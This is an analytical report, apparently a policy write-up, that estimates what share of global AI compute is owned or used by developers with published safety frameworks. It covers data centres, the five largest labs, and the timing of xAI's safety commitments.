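Adding xAI to the four hyperscalers gives a published share of about 69%, and the signed share is at least as high. Both are minimums, because other signatories may own some of the chips in the last two rows. G42 has published a framework, and Zhipu and MiniMax have signed. Most of the last row probably belongs to smaller AI cloud companies ("neoclouds") such as CoreWeave. The rest includes companies that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e in 2025, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories.

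Not counting xAI as committed lowers the share only slightly, from 69% to 66%. The same choice nearly halved the published share in the list of known training runs.

The hyperscalers' total is less certain. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the five companies at about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The figures on its website are slightly higher. With the newsletter's lower total, the published share including xAI would be about 65%.

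The estimates count chips when vendors record the sale, which may be months before the chips are running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The owners' shares change only if some install chips faster than others. xAI's share is probably a little low, because its figure is based mainly on capacity already in operation, while the hyperscalers' figures include recent deliveries.

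### Why ownership misleads

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained several of the largest known models, but they have almost no compute when it is counted by owner. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them, so most of OpenAI's compute appears under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and most of Anthropic's under Amazon and Google.

This introduces errors in both directions into the published share. Oracle's chips count as uncommitted, although OpenAI is its largest cloud customer. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the Nvidia compute Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to one site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Chips that Google, Microsoft or Amazon rent to start-ups with no safety commitments all count as committed.

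The Seoul promises cover a company's own models and do not require a company that rents out chips to find out what its customers are training. ByteDance, which carried out the largest known training run by a non-signatory, is one of Oracle's cloud customers. If ByteDance rented the same chips from Microsoft instead, the published share by ownership would rise without any new promise about ByteDance's models.

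Companies also use many of their chips for things other than frontier AI. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own Gemini models. Google and Meta also run large models that choose which advertisements and posts people see. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and these recommendation systems.

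Cloud companies own about two-thirds of AI compute. If they promised to check their customers' largest training runs, that figure would show how much compute is held by companies able to refuse a dangerous run, whoever wanted to carry it out. Without such a promise, it mostly shows which companies earn money by renting out compute.

Some laboratories are starting to buy their own chips. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, says Anthropic ordered $21 billion of the newest version in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom has also described a target of 1 gigawatt of capacity for 2026. Epoch AI converts that into roughly 600,000 chips, or nearly 1.4 million H100e at about 2.3 H100e per chip. The purchase barely changes the published share if the chips would otherwise have gone to Google, since both companies have safety frameworks.

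### The largest data centres and who uses them

Large training runs are easier when many chips are at one site, so a list of the biggest data centres is a better guide to frontier training than a count of all chips. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or operator. It ranks data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment.

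Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most sites have cooling equipment outside the buildings, where satellites can see it. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, uses their size and number of fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that estimates the power of the computers inside. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. When the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI uses those instead, which is more reliable. Its estimates of the computers' power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

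To convert a site's power into H100e, Epoch AI usually infers which chips the site contains from its estimates of what the owner was buying at the time. An error in those estimates can therefore affect the data on both sites and owners.

The table shows the five largest sites by power in late November 2026. The information on users comes from a June 2026 Epoch AI dataset. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

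| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

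The ranking of the largest data centres by power capacity has changed recently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, ranked New Carlisle first because Colossus 2 then had only 946 MW. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon's Trainium chips provide fewer H100 equivalents per megawatt than Abilene's Nvidia chips.

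The five sites have a total of 4,419 MW. Owners with published frameworks hold 81% of it, all but Oracle's 824 MW. The share is higher when counted by user, because OpenAI has a framework and uses Oracle's Abilene site. The only user in the table without a framework is Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and is not a Seoul signatory. If Cursor and the other two users of Colossus 2 split it equally, developers with frameworks would use 91% of the power at the five sites.

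A larger sample gives a similar result. The June dataset lists the capacity of each site over time, so adding up the latest figure for every site as of 11 June 2026 gives about 7.7 million H100e. (The sum leaves out one test entry that duplicates a Google site.)

| Main user | Compute (H100e) | Share | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 1,720,000 | 22% | Yes |
| Google | 1,700,000 | 22% | Yes |
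| Anthropic, including one site shared with G42 | 1,460,000 | 19% | Yes |
| Meta | 1,300,000 | 17% | Yes |
| SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic (Colossus 2) | 560,000 | 7% | All but Cursor |
| Alibaba | 130,000 | 2% | No |
| No user listed | 830,000 | 11% | Unknown |

Developers with frameworks use sites holding about 6.7 million of the 7.7 million H100e, or 88%. Excluding Colossus 2 lowers the share to 80% and removes both Cursor and any doubt about xAI's framework from the calculation. The result depends little on xAI partly because Anthropic has a deal to rent all of Colossus 1.

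Scoring the same sites by owner gives 81%. Oracle and two smaller cloud companies, Fluidstack and Nscale, have no framework, but their sites count when scored by user because they serve OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two smaller Microsoft sites count only when scored by owner, because the data list no user for them.

The 88% is probably too high for the whole world. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI compute in November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies with frameworks dominate, and sites below 100 MW are harder to find. Uncommitted developers probably account for a larger share of the compute at the missing sites than at the listed ones. The list of users is also incomplete. Epoch AI warns that arrangements between cloud companies and their tenants are often secret,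 and some Google sites, for instance, may also serve cloud customers.

Even a developer with a small share of the compute may still be able to train a frontier model. Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre, the only Chinese site in the June data, held less than 2% of the compute. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, its 130,000 H100e would reach 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about two weeks. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would take about twice as long.

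The plans for the next few years look much the same. By planned capacity, the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are:

| Site | Owner | Main users | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
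| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Owners with frameworks would hold 81% of this capacity, the same as today, and developers with frameworks would use nearly all of it. These shares could change because of QTS Cedar Rapids, which Epoch AI in June expected to become the world's largest site in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's data list no user for the site, so the published share at the largest sites will be uncertain until someone discloses who will train models there.

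### How the picture has changed since early 2025

Pilz and colleagues measured where the world's AI supercomputers were and who owned them in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The United States had about 70% of the computing performance in their dataset at the start of 2019, and China had about 20%. China's share rose to about 40% by the start of 2022, though the researchers weren't sure whether this was a real trend or a result of gaps in their data. By March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% and China about 15%.

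Private owners held about 85% of the computing performance in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. This is somewhat encouraging for safety commitments, since the main agreements are all between governments and companies. If governments or universities owned most of the machines, company commitments would cover much less of the compute.

The American lead seems to have held since then, and China's share seems to have fallen. US companies owned at least 78% of AI compute at the end of 2025, counting only the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Some of the drop from 15% to 5% comes from a change in method, because Pilz and colleagues counted supercomputers by location, while Epoch AI counts chips by the company that bought them. But Epoch AI also finds that China's share of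 ownership has decreased over time, so part of the decline is probably real.

The largest sites have grown much faster than either country's share has changed. According to Epoch AI's June data, the largest AI data centre in February 2025 was Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100e. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had more than seven times that capacity. A Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity that month, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

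Location may also become a worse guide to who controls the compute, because American developers are starting to use very large sites abroad. OpenAI, for example, will use Stargate UAE, which G42 owns. Epoch AI expects the site to have about 2 million H100e by 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now. That compute would be counted under the Emirates by country and under G42 by owner, although OpenAI's framework would govern the models trained there.

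## How much compute the five largest laboratories use

The five AI laboratories with the most compute used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly 38% of the AI compute that was probably running at the time. All five have published safety frameworks. Companies with frameworks owned much more, about two-thirds of the world total, but they rent many of those chips to others or use them for work such as choosing advertisements. The five laboratories account for 87% of the compute in the list of the largest known training runs.

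Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's frontier models. It counts the chips, owned or rented, that each laboratory has available for research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Each estimate is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation like the one for chip owners.

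| Laboratory | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | |

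The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

### How OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total compute over time. It reported this as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert the 2025 figure into a number of chips.

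OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure could refer to IT power or to the power of the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which looks too low. It then allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, and gets a median of 1,950 megawatts (MW).

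The second step is to calculate the power each chip needs. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and networking and other equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. The GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s.

OpenAI doesn't say which chips it rents, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier. That gives about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025:

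(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W) ≈ 945 H100e per MW

1,950 MW × 945 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

The full simulation also includes some A100s, which do less work per watt, and its median is 1.74 million.

OpenAI's compute can also be checked against its cloud spending, which journalists reported as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used those totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, divided it by the market price of a chip-hour, and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

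Both methods probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products and customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI did not pay for them and probably can't move them to research.

### The other four estimates

Epoch AI bases its figure for Anthropic on OpenAI's estimate, given in a memo to investors, that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Roughly half of that power probably runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per MW. The rest runs Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which provide about 977. The average for this mix is 865 H100e per MW. Multiplying that by 1,377 MW, the median power estimate after allowing for rounding and error, gives about 1.19 million H100e.

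Other evidence is mixed. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the time, and a second Amazon site in Mississippi probably added up to 200,000. Since Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere, a total above 1 million H100e is plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its Amazon and Google chips are probably cheaper, which could explain the gap. The 90% interval, from 0.84 million to 1.72 million, is wide enough to cover a fairly large error in the memo.

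For Google DeepMind, the hard part is dividing up Google's chips. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which about 69% were probably running, about half of them for its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that 35% of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models for business customers and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half:

4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI acknowledges that the 35% and 57% figures are educated guesses. Alphabet's spending supports them, since in 2025 it spent $16.76 billion on a budget line that mostly pays for shared AI research, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on all R&D. But Google also needs its chips for many other uses, including search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. DeepMind's share of the total could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds.

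Epoch AI estimates Meta's compute the same way. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were probably running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running chips, or about 892,000 H100e, to Meta's frontier division. Chips that Meta had started to rent from cloud companies bring the total to 996,000. The 52% is based on remarks by industry analysts and Meta's own statements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but later that year it spent heavily on recruiting AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

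The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest because most of its chips were at two sites that SpaceX has described to investors. Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100e and the finished part of Colossus 2 about 278,000. Epoch AI adds roughly 60,000 for rented and smaller sites. (Its launch post gives a median of 615,000, while the current run of the model gives 635,000, which would raise the total for the five by 0.3%.)

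### The five laboratories' share of world compute

The five laboratories' 6.1 million H100e is 31% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. It is 38% of the 16 million running by then if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% of the 12 million running if they take two quarters.

The 38% is the best of these figures. The 31% compares working chips with chips that may not be installed yet. The 51% is a little too high because the DeepMind and Meta estimates assume that chips take about one quarter to install. If their chips also took two quarters, DeepMind would have about 1.26 million, Meta about 0.84 million, and the five together about 5.6 million, or 47%. Epoch AI likewise concluded that the five probably had less than half of the world's running compute.

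Even if the installation time is right, the 38% share is uncertain. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 million and 7.5 million H100e, or 33% to 47% of the 16 million. Excluding SpaceXAI because its framework is weak lowers the share from 38% to 34%. The same exclusion lowers the share of known training runs by much more.

The 38% figure is a minimum estimate of the published share, because other developers with frameworks, such as Cohere, Naver and G42, also use chips, as do Microsoft and Amazon.

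### What the other chips do

About 10 million running H100e are outside the five laboratories' totals. No one has published a full breakdown, but Epoch AI's model of Google and Meta accounts for part of this compute. Excluding DeepMind's share, Google has about 0.7 million H100e for internal work, and Meta has about 0.8 million for its recommendation systems. Together these are about a tenth of the world's running compute. Google's cloud business has another 1.1 million that do not run DeepMind's models, but some of these serve Anthropic and are already counted in Anthropic's total.

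Epoch AI thinks part of the rest probably goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to models for images, sound, biology and robotics. Chinese companies, which owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute, account for a small part.

Microsoft and Amazon are the largest unknown. Both train their own large models, and Epoch AI thinks those efforts are less mature than Google's or Meta's but could still use a great deal of compute because the companies are so large. If each used 500,000 H100e for this, an illustrative figure, developers with frameworks would use at least 45% of running compute instead of 38%. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also notes that the data so far include only American laboratories, mainly because Epoch AI's researchers know that industry better.

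The five largest laboratories have little more than a third of the world's compute but carried out nearly all of the known frontier training. This is possible because final training runs use very little of the world's compute. Training the 25 models that have compute estimates in the list of largest runs took 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP in total. At a third of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could have repeated all 25 runs in less than three days.

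The chips outside the five laboratories could support very large training runs. One percent of them, about 100,000 H100e, would reach 10^26 FLOP in five weeks if one developer could gather them in one place. Few developers can, because this takes a lot of money and skilled staff, and other customers have already booked the chips for other work. The 38% figure therefore does not mean that 62% of frontier training is outside safety frameworks. But the high share in the list of known runs depends on who chooses to train large models, and that could change much faster than the number of chips.

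### Final training runs, experiments and serving users

Laboratories also use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated this for OpenAI in 2024 from figures that the company had shown investors and that journalists later reported. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also spent money on research compute, which its accounts spread over several years at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, which puts research spending at $2 billion. Training and research together come to $5 billion of R&D compute, over 70% of its total compute spending.

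It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. For smaller models such as GPT-4o, it estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. All the final runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending. The rest of the R&D money went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

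One company in one year might have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both have signed the Seoul Commitments, but neither is known to have published a framework. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each company's released models and converted them into dollars:

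cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and prices of $1.50 to $3, and match each period of spending with the models released about a quarter later.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
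| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share would be about 12%, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes research on them. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation and Zhipu doesn't, but three companies are too few to tell whether it holds in general.

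These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. For example, if experiments reached half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would perform 18% of the FLOP.

Serving users takes up much of the remaining compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so its R&D share fell as its products grew. Anthropic's R&D share rose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from the company's share prospectus that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This included $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and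 its own use of Claude. In the first half of 2025, serving customers accounted for up to 44% of a much smaller total. Anthropic gives no exact split because it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

At OpenAI's ratios, half of its 1.74 million H100e, or about 870,000, would go to R&D. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, they would use 87,000 H100e, or 5% of the total. A laboratory could double its largest run by shifting a few percent of its chips, and outsiders would see no change in its chip count.

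A laboratory's chip count is therefore a poor proxy for how much frontier training it does. The table compares each laboratory's share of the five laboratories' total chips with its share of their total compute in the list of known runs up to mid-2025.

| Laboratory | Share of the five's chips | Share of the five's known training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 6% |
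| Anthropic | 19% | 27% |
| Meta | 16% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 45% |

Some of the mismatch comes from limits in the data. Four of Google's six listed models have no compute estimate, and the chip counts are from December 2025, while the training runs go back to 2022. But SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five laboratories and still trained the largest model on the list, Grok-3.

Chip counts are better than a list of training runs at showing who could carry out a large run. They can also include the chips a company uses to serve its models, which are relevant because safety frameworks cover deployment as well as training. For example, Anthropic's framework covers the models that answer its customers' questions.

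### The forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will take a larger share

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that two of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic, may come to use most of the world's AI compute. On its September estimates, they together had 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% of the 16 million running worldwide. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock grew about threefold in 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it could afford to rent far more compute.

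In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of world compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five.

*Compute Forecast*, published with the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, projects that the two or three largest developers will each hold 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by December 2027. It projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100 equivalents by that date. OpenAI already held about 11% at the end of 2025.

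Later data mostly strengthen Epoch AI's case. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. Both rates are below the threefold growth assumed in the illustration. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and the other assumptions stay the same, the two laboratories' share doubles in about 1.6 years and reaches 80% in a little over three years.

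By November, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* showed OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so threefold growth in spending buys nearly four times the compute, the rate Epoch AI assumed. Anthropic has also arranged for about 3.5 GW of further capacity from 2027, two and a half times its estimated total at the end of 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

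The December 2025 figures are out of date for the same reason. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, a third of the compute the five laboratories were using nine months earlier.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the growth in its illustration can't continue indefinitely. Cloud companies have already promised much of the world's compute to other customers under long contracts, so the two laboratories would have to outbid those customers. Once the laboratories used most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling that spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

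If OpenAI and Anthropic did reach 80% of all AI compute in use, the share held by companies with published frameworks would be at least 80%, up from a minimum of 38%, even if no other company wrote a framework. That share would also depend mainly on what the two companies kept in their frameworks.

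## xAI and other new laboratories

xAI went from its launch in July 2023 to the largest known training run in the world in about 19 months. It signed the Seoul Commitments along the way, but it trained both Grok-3 and its successor, Grok 4, before it had a final safety framework. If compute counts as covered only when the framework came first, the published share of the known runs up to mid-2025 falls from 88% to 49% or less.

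The other newcomers outside China, Inflection, Mistral and Aramco, together account for 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list, or 5% of the known total. One well-funded company can change such a share quickly, as xAI did.

### xAI's models and its promises, in order

The table lists xAI's training runs and data centres alongside its safety commitments. The chip counts come from Epoch AI's site histories *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

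| Date | Models and chips | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Elon Musk launches xAI | |
| May 2024 | | Signs at Seoul |
| August 2024 | Grok-2 released (3.0 × 10^25 FLOP) | |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 reaches 100,000 H100e | |
| 10 February 2025 | | First draft framework, for future models only |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok-3 released (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) | |
| May 2025 | | Misses its own deadline for an updated version |
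| July 2025 | Grok 4 released (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) | |
| 20 August 2025 | | First final framework |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 starts running | |
| 30 December 2025 | | New version, to comply with California's law |
| February 2026 | xAI merges with SpaceX | |
| 30 June 2026 | | New version, following the EU Code |

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The file name of xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) has the same date. xAI wrote that it expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded Grok-3, released on 17 February. xAI kept this wording in a copy dated 20 February.

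Even if xAI was still training Grok-3 on all of Colossus 1 between the draft and the release, it had done at least nine-tenths of the training by 10 February. The 200,000 H100e that Colossus 1 had by 17 February perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week at a third of peak speed, which is 9% of Grok-3's total.

The draft also left its most important part, the risk limits, for a later version. xAI listed tests of dangerous knowledge, such as questions on laboratory work with viruses, and gave the limit for each as "X%" with an example in brackets. The example for the virology test was 15%. The best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4% on that test, and expert virologists averaged 22.1%. A model as capable as those could have met a 15% limit only if its safeguards made it refuse or fail many of the questions. That would have been a demanding rule, but 15% was only an example. xAI also kept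 the option of releasing a model that exceeded a limit if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

xAI promised the later version within three months. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported on 13 May that the company had missed the deadline, which The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the final text, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), about six weeks later.

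The final text covers all of xAI's models, but some of its commitments are weaker than the draft's. It replaces the draft's table of limits with two conditions for deploying a model: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. In the draft, xAI said it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it materially and unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe, but in the final version it said only that it "may". ailabwatch argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and that the framework reduces risk very little.

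Legislation had more influence on the two versions since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states that it complies with California's Senate Bill 53 and adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the earlier text focused on more than 100 deaths. Both texts also count damage of more than $1 billion. The December version keeps the two numerical limits.

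xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, follows the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code. It commits the company to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. That is a condition for halting development, which METR had found missing in December 2025, so the main reason for treating xAI as uncommitted is weaker than it was. But xAI makes the determination itself, and although it refers to risk tiers and thresholds when it explains the test, it gives no numbers for them there.

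The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, whose evidence ends four weeks before that version took effect, gave xAI an F overall. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine, with a score of 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no tests of whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The June text addresses the last of these on paper by requiring the evaluations before public release, but AI research is still not among its four main risk areas.

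Unlike Grok-3 and Grok 4, any models trained at Colossus 2 were trained with an xAI framework in force, because the site started running in October 2025, two months after the final framework. Musk said in May 2026 that the next generation of Grok was training there, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. measuredai's newsletter *xAI's Colossus Cluster* identifies that model as Grok 5 and dates Grok 4.3 to April 2026.

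Epoch AI's list of large runs ends before either model, but xAI's chips suggest their possible scale. Colossus 2 had about 556,000 H100e in April 2026. Training on all of them for three months at a third of peak speed would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Grok-2, Grok-3 and Grok 4 combined. xAI probably could not use the whole site for one run, but most of its training compute could soon date from after its framework.

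### Does a promise made after training count?

Taking the dates of commitments into account changes the share of compute held by developers with published frameworks much more than the share held by signatories. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and Colossus 1 had only 25,000 H100e that August, so nearly all of Grok-3's training took place after xAI signed, but it was finished before xAI published its framework.

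One reason to count Grok-3 anyway is that frameworks cover more than training. xAI's two numerical limits are conditions for deployment, which continues long after training ends. From 20 August 2025, xAI had a public standard for every Grok model it still offered to users, including the older ones. xAI also did not break its Seoul commitment by starting a very large run in 2024, because signatories had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. And if the purpose of the share is to show who holds the means to train the next frontier model, the relevant commitments are the developer's present ones.

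The first reason against is that a company that intends to stop at a certain level of danger has to choose that level before reaching it. Grok-3 had been public for six months when xAI published its first firm limits. Until then, xAI had named no level at which it would hold a model back, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether it should have held back Grok-3. Some of the danger also begins as soon as training ends, because someone could steal the weights. In August 2025, xAI claimed its security could stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state, but thieves working for states are the most capable.

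Counting late commitments in full would also weaken the incentive to make them early, because a developer that trained first and published a framework afterwards would look the same in the statistics as one that wrote its rules in advance. The share would rise after each new framework even if none had ever affected a training run.

Whether to count late promises depends on the purpose of the share. Counting them is reasonable for describing who governs the models in use today, and it gives 88%. A share meant to show whether promises constrained the largest runs should exclude Grok-2 and Grok-3, which gives 49%, the same as rejecting xAI's framework as too weak. The 49% is a maximum, because other developers also trained some of their early models before they wrote a framework, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

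### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives its size as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 276,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February, remains the owner, according to Alderson (2026) in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*.

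SpaceX had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. It had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Colossus 1 mixes three kinds of Nvidia chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that this made it poorly suited to training Grok. Anthropic was short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

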